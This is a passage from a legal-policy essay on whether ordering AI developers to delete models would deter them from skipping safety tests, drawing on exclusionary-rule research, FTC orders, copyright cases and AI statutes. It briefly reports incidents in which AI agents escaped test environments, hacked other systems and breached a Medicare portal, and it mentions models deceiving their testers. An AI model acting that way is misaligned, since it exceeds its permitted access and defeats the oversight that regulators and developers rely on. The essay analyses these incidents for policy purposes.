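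Gould and Mastrofski's observations of patrol officers are better evidence for a low p, since almost none of the unconstitutional searches they saw could have come to a judge's attention. Even when a case reaches court, the defence lawyer has to file a motion to challenge the search. Nir and Liu (2021) interviewed and surveyed defence lawyers for *Defending Constitutional Rights in Imbalanced Courtrooms*, and the lawyers often concluded that filing was futile because of who held power in their local courts. Defendants therefore challenge searches less reliably than supporters of the rule tend to assume.

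### Who bears the loss

By the time a judge excludes evidence, the officer has already made the arrest, so the prosecutor is the one who loses the case. Rubinstein (2024), in *The Prosecutor-Oriented Exclusionary Rule*, argues that officers typically care little about convictions, and that the exclusionary rule works mainly through prosecutors, who fear losing cases and are experts on the local rules. Prosecutors have no formal authority over the police but can influence them. Many have used this influence to promote lawful searches, while others have remained passive.

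The seven-city study supports Rubinstein's account. In several of the cities, officers had prosecutors review their warrant applications before a judge saw them, and the study concluded that the exclusionary rule gave police an incentive to obey the law even though judges seldom excluded evidence. Orfield's narcotics officers in Chicago are a partial exception to the account, because they felt personally punished when they lost a conviction.

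For an officer to learn from excluded evidence, someone also has to tell him or his department why the judge excluded it. Nir (2020), in *Empowering the Exclusionary Rule*, read suppression motions and hearings from one American city and found detailed accounts of pretextual stops and searches that went too far. She proposes that police departments use these records to plan training and to identify officers who need early correction. Her proposal suggests that departments don't already do this routinely.

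Rosenthal argues in *Seven Theses in Grudging Defense of the Exclusionary Rule* that excluding evidence has political consequences, because a sheriff or mayor may have to explain to voters why a guilty man went free. The police department loses no money when a judge excludes a gun from evidence.

Deletion is different because the developer owns the model it would lose, so C is clearly above zero. If the loss is likely enough, the people who bear it can act to prevent it, because the company's directors have the authority that Rubinstein's prosecutors lack. Directors can forbid a release until they have seen the test results, and dismiss a manager who ignores them.

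### How likely the loss has to be

Let G be how much more a developer gains by skipping a required safety step than by obeying, and let p now be the chance of a deletion order. The developer keeps all of G if nobody orders deletion, which has probability 1 − p.

If an order does come, the developer keeps only K, the part of the gain that deletion doesn't reach, such as revenue it has already earned and what its engineers have learned. It spends R on training a lawful replacement, and it pays a fine, F. On average, skipping the step is therefore worth

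(1 − p) × G + p × (K − R − F).

The threat deters a developer that cares only about the average outcome if this sum is below zero, which is the same as

p > G / (G − K + R + F).

The denominator is Cicchini's C, the difference in payoff between getting away with the breach and getting caught. The table shows some example cases, with illustrative amounts in millions of dollars.

| Penalty | G | K | R | F | Deters if p is above |
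|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and a token fine | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Deletion and a large fine | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.38 |
| A large fine without deletion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| Late deletion and a token fine | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 1 | No value of p |

With a token fine, deletion deters this developer only if it is almost certain to happen. With a large fine instead, the necessary probability falls to 38%. Without deletion, the large fine would have to be 67% likely to deter the developer, so deletion adds deterrence, provided that regulators are about as willing to order both penalties as the fine alone.

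In the last row, the threat fails even if the developer is certain that the order will come. The developer keeps $900 million of its gain and pays $501 million for the replacement and the fine, so it ends up $399 million better off than if it had obeyed. The threat fails whenever K is at least R + F. Since a higher chance of being caught would not deter this developer, the regulator has to act sooner or raise the fine.

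Deletion deters much less when it is delayed. If the developer adds $50 million a month to what it can keep and faces only a token fine, even certain deletion stops deterring it after about ten months. An immediate order, which would leave it with nothing (K = 0), deters at any probability above 67%, the same threshold as for the $1,500 million fine alone.

The rebuild cost may also fall over time. A developer that was about to replace its model loses little when a regulator makes it delete the old one, since it would have paid for the next training run anyway. But R should also include the sales the developer loses while it has no model to offer. For a company with one main product, these could exceed the cost of training.

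### Managers, investors and rivals

The formula treats a company as one person, but the managers who decide whether to skip a test have their own gains and losses. Suppose an executive owns 1% of the developer in the second row of the table and will receive a $5 million bonus if the model comes out on schedule. She keeps the bonus even if a regulator later orders deletion. If she had only her share of the company's gains and losses to consider, any probability of deletion above 38% would deter her. With the bonus, the probability would have to be above 58%. A manager who owns no shares may have nothing to lose except his job, and he may have left by the time anyone discovers that the test was skipped.

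Companies can correct this by deferring bonuses or reclaiming them after a breach, and a board that fears having its model deleted has good reason to do so. Still, the police evidence gives little reason to expect that penalties will reach the person responsible, and a board under pressure to release a model may prefer not to ask many questions.

Investors don't necessarily want more caution than managers do, because they can lose only what they invested. An investor with shares in several rival laboratories may also recover part of a loss in one of them when its customers move to the others. Lenders have more reason to be careful, because they don't share in the extra profit from an early release but may not be repaid if the company loses its main product. They could ask for proof that the company has done the tests before they lend.

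Competition between laboratories can increase the gain from skipping a step much more than it increases the penalty. Suppose the first company to release a new kind of model wins most of the customers, which doubles G to $2,000 million and K to $800 million. If R stays at $500 million and the fine at $1,500 million, the probability needed rises from 38% to 63%, and with a token fine even 100% would not be enough.

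However, the same competition can make losing a model more costly. If rivals would take another $1,000 million of business while the developer trained a replacement, R would rise to $1,500 million and the probability needed would fall back to 48%. The threat is therefore probably strongest against a laboratory with a valuable lead. A laboratory that is far behind and expects to fail unless it catches up has much less to lose.

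If several leading laboratories skip the same test, each may also expect a regulator to hesitate to delete all their models. A laboratory that ran the test has an interest in reporting the others, but it usually can't see what they did before release.

### Why a harsher order may come less often

The formula has separate terms for p and the size of the loss, but a larger loss can make officials less willing to impose it, as with judges in Chicago's heater cases. Tonja Jacobi, a law professor, argues in *The Law and Economics of the Exclusionary Rule* (2011) that jurors who know courts sometimes withhold sound evidence may suspect they aren't seeing all of it, and convict on less evidence. If they do, the prosecution loses less from exclusion than it appears to.

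In most cases a jury would not decide whether to delete a model, but regulators and judges can avoid the decision by accepting a test that the developer ran late, treating the breach as a paperwork error, or settling for a promise to do better. They are more likely to do this when more people use the model. The p in the formula is the chance that someone orders deletion, which can be low even if regulators detect nearly every breach.

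A law that made deletion compulsory could weaken deterrence if regulators then imposed penalties less often. Suppose regulators would fine the developer in the table $1,500 million in 70% of cases if a fine were the only penalty, but would impose both the fine and deletion in only 30%. The fine alone would deter the developer, because 70% is above the 67% needed for deterrence, but the fine and deletion together would not, because they would need to be imposed in 38% of cases.

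A law could avoid some of this by letting regulators fine the developer without ordering deletion. If they fined it in half of all cases, the expected fine of $750 million would be too small to deter it. Also ordering deletion in about 45% of the cases in which they imposed a fine would make the expected loss large enough. But a fine of slightly more than $2,000 million, imposed equally often, would also deter the developer, without destroying anything. The argument for deletion is therefore strongest where the law caps fines at a low level or the developer cannot pay a large one.

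### How anyone would find out

Before a developer loses a model, somebody has to notice the skipped step, a regulator has to prove it, and an agency or court has to choose deletion. If the chances of these three events are, say, 60%, 80% and 50%, the chance of a deletion order is only 24%. Nobody has measured the real numbers for AI. A regulator might learn of a skipped test in three main ways, all of which have weaknesses.

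The first is an incident in which a model does something harmful, which gives investigators a reason to ask which tests the developer ran. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Most dated from May or June. In one case that June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

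These disclosures show that a company may know about a problem months before the public does, and K grows during those months. They don't show that OpenAI skipped a required test, since a model can misbehave after passing every test. Nobody has a reason to investigate an untested model that causes no visible harm. And if a company could lose its model by admitting an incident, it will be less willing to publish incidents voluntarily.

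Employees are a better source, because a skipped test is hard to hide from the people who would have run it. Suppose that 20 employees know about it and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it is 46%. If the developer lets only five know, the chance falls to 14%. The true figures could be different, since colleagues influence each other, but a developer that wants to hide a breach has a reason to keep its safety team small.

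California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) protects safety staff at leading developers from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. But AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so an engineer whose report leads to deletion may still lose much of her savings. She may also put her colleagues' jobs at risk. A harsher penalty can therefore discourage reporting and make the breach harder to discover.

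Fines have an advantage here because a regulator can share the money with the person who reported the breach, while deletion on its own raises no money to share. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. On the same terms, a $1.5 billion fine would bring an informant at least $150 million, more than enough to make up for most employees' lost shares.

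Outside evaluators are the third source. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about them, assessed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers the danger of AI automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw more than the public text, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the updated review.

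Outside review can evidently influence what a developer tells the public. But evaluators who rely on a company's documents and answers would struggle to catch deliberate deception, such as a false test record.

Access to the models themselves helps with part of this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the unedited text in which the models reason before they answer. An evaluator with this access can run some tests itself and compare the results with the developer's, but it can't tell from the model whether the developer ran a required test before release.

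Evaluators inside the company have a better chance. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

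METR has already used its access to contradict Anthropic. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was speeding up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the published conclusion.

People who work alongside a company's staff could well notice that a model was about to be released without test results, before the developer had earned anything from it. That would both raise p and lower K. But OpenAI's evaluators work within an agreed scope, which may not include checking every required step, and publishing a criticism is different from bringing a case to a regulator. A developer that plans to skip tests is also unlikely to invite evaluators in. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for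 the government, and a bank cannot turn them away.

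## What deletion orders have required, and who could issue one for a safety breach

Between 2019 and January 2025, the FTC issued at least ten orders requiring companies to delete models or algorithms, all in cases about personal data. Wilf-Townsend finds that the wording changed little from one order to the next. The companies differed much more in how much they still stood to lose from deletion.

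| Company | Date | What it had to delete besides the data | Its position by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | November 2019 | Algorithms or equations that came even partly from Facebook users' data | Bankrupt |
| Everalbum | May 2021 | Models developed even partly from misled users' data | Had closed its photo app but still sold face recognition |
| WW International (Kurbo app) | March 2022 | Models developed even partly from children's data | In business |
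| Ring | June 2023 | Models developed from the review of customers' videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible | In business, owned by Amazon |
| Edmodo | June 2023 | Models developed even partly from pupils' data | Had closed its American service |
| Rite Aid | February 2024 | Models derived even partly from customers' photos and videos | In bankruptcy, and had stopped using face recognition in 2020 |
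| X-Mode | April 2024 | Models and derived data developed even partly from location data | In business |
| Avast | June 2024 | Models or software based on customers' browsing data | Had closed the subsidiary that sold the data |
| Mobilewalla | January 2025 | Much the same as X-Mode | In business |
| Gravy Analytics | January 2025 | Much the same as X-Mode | In business |

The FTC gave Cambridge Analytica ten days to destroy the data and everything derived from it, and to name under oath everyone it had shared the data with. But the firm had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC also settled with the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, and with Aleksandr Kogan, who had built the app that collected the data. Both had to destroy any algorithms derived from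 it. Those settlements may have mattered more than the order, since either man could have taken the work to a new company.

Half of the ten companies had gone bankrupt or closed the business the complaint was about before the order came. By then they had little to lose from deletion, so their rivals had little reason to fear it. Everalbum is a partial exception. It had trained its model on users' photos and public datasets and was selling face recognition to other businesses under the name Paravision, so the order covered something it could still sell.

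Ring, which makes home security cameras, got an exception for deletion that was "technically infeasible". Deleting a whole model is rarely hard, but it can be hard to find every model that learned from a particular set of videos, especially if the company kept no log. In that case, the exception rewards the company for not keeping one. X-Mode, a location data broker, could keep its products if it obtained people's consent or made the data anonymous or no longer sensitive.

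### What Amazon kept

On May 31, 2023, the same day it announced the Ring settlement, the FTC announced one with Ring's owner, Amazon, over the voice assistant Alexa. Amazon had kept recordings of children's voices and used them to improve Alexa's speech recognition, while misleading parents about deleting them. It paid a $25 million penalty and had to stop using the recordings for new or improved models once the law required their deletion. But it could keep every model it had already trained on them, so Wilf-Townsend is right not to count Alexa as a model-deletion case, though some commentators do.

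In 2019 settlements with the FTC, Google also kept YouTube's recommendation system and Facebook kept its face-recognition technology, but the FTC had not yet begun to order model deletion. In January 2025, the same month as the last two orders in the table, the FTC settled a case over children's data with the video-game company Cognosphere without asking it to delete any model.

The FTC has ordered deletion from WW International and Ring, both going concerns, and Ring had one of the world's richest companies behind it, so weakness alone probably doesn't explain which companies receive these orders. The terms of the Alexa settlement may reflect the company's ability to resist, or children's recordings may have contributed only a small part of a speech system trained on millions of adults. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which explanation is right, and ten orders are too few to separate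 the effect of a company's size from that of the share of its model that came from unlawful data.

For a leading AI laboratory, the two explanations have much the same implication. It has a very valuable model, good lawyers, and so much training data that any unlawful part is a small share, so it resembles Alexa more than Everalbum. Because the FTC obtained all but the first of these orders by agreement, a company that valued its model highly could offer a larger payment or stricter promises in return for keeping it.

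### How anyone knows that a company complied

A company that deletes a model usually reports the deletion to the regulator. The regulator can ask for a sworn statement, which makes lying risky. But to be certain, it would have to search every server and backup and know which later models were trained using the deleted one.

The case of the face-recognition company Clarifai shows how little outsiders may learn. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in 2014 Clarifai's founder, Matthew Zeiler, asked a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid for its data, writing that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million photos, with location and demographic data, without a formal agreement and against its own privacy policy.

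The FTC opened an investigation after a newspaper article in 2019 and settled with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026. On April 7, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai made the statement about its models nine days later, to the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, rather than to the FTC. Trahan called the deletion "a step in the right direction" and said the FTC should never have settled for less.

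If Clarifai's statement is accurate, it deleted the models without being ordered to. The FTC had not accused it of anything. But twelve years had passed since Clarifai received the photos, and it did not say how long it had used the models. Customers who licensed a model, and later systems trained using one, may still have capabilities derived from the photos. A company probably loses very little by deleting a model that old.

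It is even harder to establish whether the orders changed what other companies do. A good test would compare how carefully companies handled training data before and after 2019, and would have to separate the effect of the orders from the effects of new state privacy laws and the growing number of copyright suits.

In August 2026, TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, settled claims that they had collected young children's data without parents' consent and violated a 2019 FTC order. They agreed to pay $300 million, and another $100 million once a court cancels an earlier decree, according to the law-firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (August 25, 2026)* (2026). The 2019 order predated the first model-deletion order, so the case doesn't show whether deletion deters violations. It does suggest that an order and a promise to comply are not enough to deter a company whose business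 depends on the data.

### The FTC since 2025

Deletion was a common term in privacy settlements under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025. Her successors have been less interested in requiring it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to review its orders and to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the commissioners decided that the facts in the original complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order did not benefit consumers.

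Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that the agency had become less interested in AI safety and in the use of personal information to train models, and had shifted its attention to exaggerated claims about AI products and to protecting minors. The OkCupid settlement fits this description, since it required neither deletion nor payment. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

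Commissioner Mark Meador, speaking for himself, called deletion one of the "more extreme measures" but said that all options remained on the table and that a remedy has to solve the problem. Hughes and Whitford, who reported his remarks, thought that deletion could fall out of use. The agency has not renounced the remedy, but a developer deciding in 2026 how seriously to take the threat would notice that the agency, which invented deletion orders, has stopped seeking them in cases where it once might have.

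The FTC's legal power to order deletion is also untested. Companies have settled instead of challenging it, and according to Wilf-Townsend, no court had ruled by 2025 on when the remedy is appropriate. He thinks the power probably exists. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that one section of the FTC Act does not let the agency recover money for past wrongs, but still lets it seek orders about future conduct. An order to delete a model takes no money and prevents future use, so that ruling should not bar it. A judge would then weigh the interests of both sides and the public.

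### Copyright suits

Unlike the FTC, copyright owners can rely on a statute that mentions destruction. Section 503(b) of the Copyright Act says that a court "may order the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of unlawful copies and of items that can be used to reproduce them. Congress had in mind items such as printing plates and film negatives. The New York Times relied on this section when it sued OpenAI in December 2023 and asked for the destruction of all GPT and other language models that incorporate its articles. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson had counted sixteen copyright complaints against makers of generative AI by February 2024, four of which asked for destruction outright.

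To use the section against a model, a newspaper has to argue that the model is like a printing plate because users can get whole articles out of it. Even if that argument succeeds, the judge can refuse to order destruction. As with any injunction, the judge would weigh the hardships to both sides and consider whether money would repair the injury and what the public interest requires. OpenAI would have a substantial argument that destroying a model with hundreds of millions of users would harm the public.

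The largest settlement so far did not require the developer to destroy or retrain any model. A group of authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books, and to destroy the files it had taken from two pirate libraries. Alsup's ruling partly explains why the models were spared, since he had faulted the library and not the training. The settlement released only past claims, so Anthropic remained exposed to later ones. The newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* that in its October 2026 prospectus the company defended both the acquisition and the use of its data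 as fair, while warning investors about copyright liability.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to help train a legal search tool. A federal judge rejected Ross's fair-use defence in February 2025, but the company had closed in 2021, so it no longer had a business that could lose the tool. The judge asked the Third Circuit appeals court to decide whether the summaries were original enough for copyright protection and whether Ross's copying was fair. Neither question concerned what should happen to a model after a finding of infringement.

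European judges have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training material. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, in a case about nine well-known songs. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that storing them in the weights was copying, and that OpenAI had to stop. A week earlier the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in a suit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, ruling that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy because they did not store any pictures. The Munich reasoning affects the model more directly, since a developer that may not store the lyrics has to change the weights or stop using them where the ruling applies, but this is much less than an order to destroy the whole model.

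One private settlement has gone further than most judgments. When Warner Music settled with the music generator Suno in November 2025, Suno agreed to launch new models trained on licensed music during 2026 and to retire its existing ones at that point. Suno could therefore keep earning from the old models until it had replacements. A developer would find this much easier to accept than immediate deletion, and for the same reason it would do less to deter other developers.

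Texas also sought deletion under privacy law when it sued Meta over face recognition, a case Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the European Union's privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 that those regulators can order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data if milder measures would not be enough.

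### What the safety laws allow

All these powers apply only to wrongdoing that involves data or copying. A developer that used lawful data but skipped a safety test would fall under newer laws, which mostly provide for fines.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

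The Act contains no list of compulsory tests, but a developer breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its own framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. That is a trivial sum for a company of this size, and the Act gives no power to withdraw or destroy the model. The attorney general might seek an injunction under California's general law on unfair business practices, but a judge would probably hesitate to order destruction under a general law when the specific one provides only for a fine. The Act also gives developers a reason to promise less, since they cannot be fined for skipping a test their framework never mentions.

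New York nearly went further. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

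The European Union's AI Act has the strongest powers of the three. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the dangers. A developer that skips the evaluation breaks the law, whether or not it promised to do one. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which means up to €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

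Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it back from those who use it or disabling it. After a recall in Europe, a developer would still have the weights and could sell access elsewhere.

European law includes a power to order destruction, but it covers AI systems rather than the general-purpose models underneath them. The AI Act brings AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that screens job applicants, under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. When a product breaks the rules or endangers people, Article 16 of that regulation lets national authorities require steps that include "destroying the product or otherwise rendering it inoperable". An authority might therefore be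 able to make a company destroy the screening tool, if nothing milder were adequate. The underlying model comes under the Commission's separate powers, and the article that covers it goes no further than recall. The drafters were presumably thinking of dangerous toys and faulty appliances, where destroying one item does not affect anyone else's.

| Law | How a skipped test could break it | Maximum fine | Power over the model |
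|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's published framework promised the test | $1 million per violation | None stated |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million | No express power to destroy it |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Act requires the evaluation itself | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
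| FTC Act | The developer misled customers about the test, or harmed them unfairly | None for a first offence of this kind | Orders about future conduct, which have included deletion |

The timing of the breach also matters under the EU law, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory that uses an untested model internally for months may therefore be outside the law during the period when it gains most from having skipped the test, unless regulators treat this internal use as more than research.

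### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* linked the demands to growing public concern about the most advanced models. Each company's demand is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the agency also demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. People at other AI companies have received similar demands.

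The FTC's investigation is not an accusation, and the agency has not said what remedy it would seek. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in the design of its models. Such changes would be closer to capability rollback than to deletion.

The inquiry does show how a safety breach could fall under the authority of the FTC, which has ordered deletion before. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, and then releases one without that test, the FTC can act against the statement as deceptive, even though no federal statute requires the test. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so its main remedy is an order about future conduct.

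The FTC would have trouble turning a false statement about safety testing into an order to destroy the model. In the data cases, the agency could say that the model came from the deception. Here the model would be the same if the developer had told the truth, and by Slaughter's own account the agency's relief must be "reasonably tailored" to the violation. A developer's lawyers would argue that the tailored remedy is to run the test and correct the statement. The nearest precedent, the five-year ban on Rite Aid's use of face recognition, suggests an intermediate remedy. The FTC could forbid a developer to offer a model until outsiders had tested it, and could seek fines if the developer broke the order.

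Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The research exemption is likely to be a main point of dispute. The companies can argue that the incidents happened during testing, before release. The Commission can answer that a test that reaches other people's computers becomes a test in real-world conditions, even if no one intended it. If the Commission wins that argument, it can use Articles 93 and 101 to impose fines or order restrictions, withdrawal or recall, but not destruction.

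### A bill that would have allowed deletion

California's legislature has considered deletion as a remedy for unsafe development. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions before and after training. An early version would have let the attorney general ask a court for orders "including deletion of the covered model and the weights utilized in that model". It also included fines of up to 10% of the model's development cost, and 30% for later violations.

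The bill would have let a court order deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped a precaution but was lucky, or had built a harmless model, would have paid the fine and kept the model. This is a weak deterrent because a developer that felt sure its model was safe would not expect a deletion order.

The legislature amended the bill substantially before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener introduced SB 53 the next year, and it became law without a provision for deleting a model.

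## What a skipped safety step yields, and whether it can be taken back

A law that let courts delete a model because its developer skipped a test would have a causation problem. Skipping the test mainly saves the developer time, and the developer would have had the model anyway.

### The officers who did not wait

The US Supreme Court's *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006) shows how this problem can decide a case. Detroit police had a valid warrant to search Booker Hudson's home for drugs and guns. The Fourth Amendment normally requires officers to knock, announce themselves and give the people inside a reasonable time to open the door. These officers announced themselves but waited only three to five seconds before going in, where they found cocaine and a loaded gun. Michigan admitted that the officers had entered too soon, so the justices had to decide only whether the prosecution could use the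 drugs and gun as evidence.

They held, by five votes to four, that it could. Justice Scalia reasoned that officers with a warrant would have found the gun and the drugs even if they had waited. He added that a court may admit even evidence that the police found only because of the breach, if excluding it would not serve the interest behind the broken rule. People may keep their possessions from the government's view until a judge issues a warrant, so excluding evidence is a fitting response to a search without one. The duty to knock protects people from violence, broken doors and the indignity of meeting the police in their nightclothes, but it has never entitled anyone to hide what a warrant describes. Justice Kennedy agreed. He did not think anyone could properly say that skipping a 20-second pause caused a discovery if the officers then searched lawfully for five hours.

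Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the officers found the gun because an unlawful entry had put them in the house. Their warrant authorized only a search that followed the rules, he reasoned, just as a warrant for Tuesday would not let the police in on Monday. He also rejected the argument about interests, arguing that courts exclude contraband found in unlawful searches to deter future ones, even though the Fourth Amendment does not exist to protect contraband.

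A few seconds can also matter more than the majority's argument suggests. In an earlier drugs case, the Court accepted a wait of 15 to 20 seconds because a suspect could get rid of the drugs in that time. Hudson might have got rid of his cocaine that quickly, but probably not his gun. Scalia answered that officers who reasonably suspect that evidence will be destroyed do not have to knock at all.

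In AI, a test before release resembles the knock, and a review that a developer must pass before training resembles the warrant. On the majority's reasoning, a court should not make a developer delete a model for skipping a pre-release test, since the developer would have had the model anyway. Breyer could reply that permission to release a tested model does not cover releasing an untested one.

But the majority also relied on how little officers gain by not waiting, and Scalia concluded that "massive deterrence is hardly required". This part of the argument does not apply to a developer that can release a model weeks earlier by skipping a test, because its incentive is much stronger. *Hudson* therefore offers a reason not to require deletion when a developer skips a pre-release test, but no reason to avoid other severe penalties.

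Scalia also feared endless disputes over how many seconds officers should have waited, whereas a court can easily establish whether they had a warrant. Similarly, a regulator can more easily find out whether a developer ran a test than whether it ran the test well. Severe automatic penalties therefore suit skipped tests better than badly run ones.

### An omitted test before release

Suppose a required test takes six weeks and costs $5 million. A developer finishes a model on March 1, skips the test and releases the model the same day. It gains six weeks of sales and saves $5 million.

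In September a regulator finds out and orders the developer to withdraw the model until it has passed the test. If the developer starts testing then, it loses about as much time on the market as it gained in the spring. But if it ran the test quietly over the summer, it can hand over the results and resume sales the next day. The regulator therefore needs to set a minimum suspension of six weeks, however quickly the developer passes the test.

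Even that may be too short, because six weeks can be worth less to the developer in September than in March. By then it may have signed up customers who will put up with an interruption, or it may be about to replace the model anyway. Suspending the replacement too would solve the second problem. The regulator also has to allow for the developers it never catches. If it catches one in three, it would have to suspend the model for about eighteen weeks to cancel the average gain.

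If the model fails the late test, the developer has gained much more than six weeks, because it could not lawfully have released the model in that form at all. Every sale therefore came from the breach. The matching remedy is to take the profit from those sales and keep the model off the market until the developer has repaired it. If no repair works, the danger can justify deleting the model.

### Training without a required review

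Suppose instead that outside reviewers must approve the plan for any very large training run, and that each review takes three months. A developer starts training without asking them. By the time a regulator finds out, the developer has finished a model it had no permission to make.

What the developer gained by skipping the review depends on what the reviewers would have decided. If they would have approved the plan unchanged, the developer gained three months, and the regulator could offset this by sealing the model for as long. The seal would have to cover internal use too, or the developer would keep part of its head start.

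The reviewers might instead have approved the plan on the condition that the developer leave research on dangerous viruses out of the training data. The model's detailed knowledge of virology then comes from the breach, and the developer should have to retrain the model without that research or find another way to remove the knowledge. If the reviewers would have rejected the plan, the developer gained the whole model from the breach, and deleting the model takes away everything it gained.

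Reviewers who first see the plan after training will find it hard to judge it as they would have before. The developer may have spent $100 million by then, and a refusal would destroy something valuable. A developer that expects reviewers to give in has a reason to train first and ask afterwards. Lawmakers could remove much of that reason by making deletion the default when a developer trains without a review, and requiring the developer to justify any milder remedy.

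### Building a model without its safeguards

Developers add some required safeguards only after a model's main training, such as further training to refuse dangerous requests or a filter that checks the model's answers. Leaving these out saves time and money and may please some customers, but it barely changes the model's underlying abilities. The regulator can keep the model off the market until the developer has added the safeguards, and for at least as long as the time the developer saved by skipping them.

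Other safeguards limit what a model learns. If a developer is required to filter weapons research out of its training data and doesn't, the model may acquire an ability that the filter would have prevented. This breach resembles the use of unlawful data, and the causal argument for removing the ability is strongest here. Training the model to refuse questions about weapons would be a poor substitute, because anyone who got past the refusals could still get the knowledge.

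A developer might also omit a safeguard against bad behaviour that a model can learn in training, such as deceiving its users. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes experiments that removed deceptive behaviour from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Ordinary further training on a few dozen examples could undo the removal. A developer that offers to correct such a model afterwards may therefore be promising more than it can deliver. Testing the model late is also less reassuring if it may deceive its testers.

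### Retraining, and designs with removable parts

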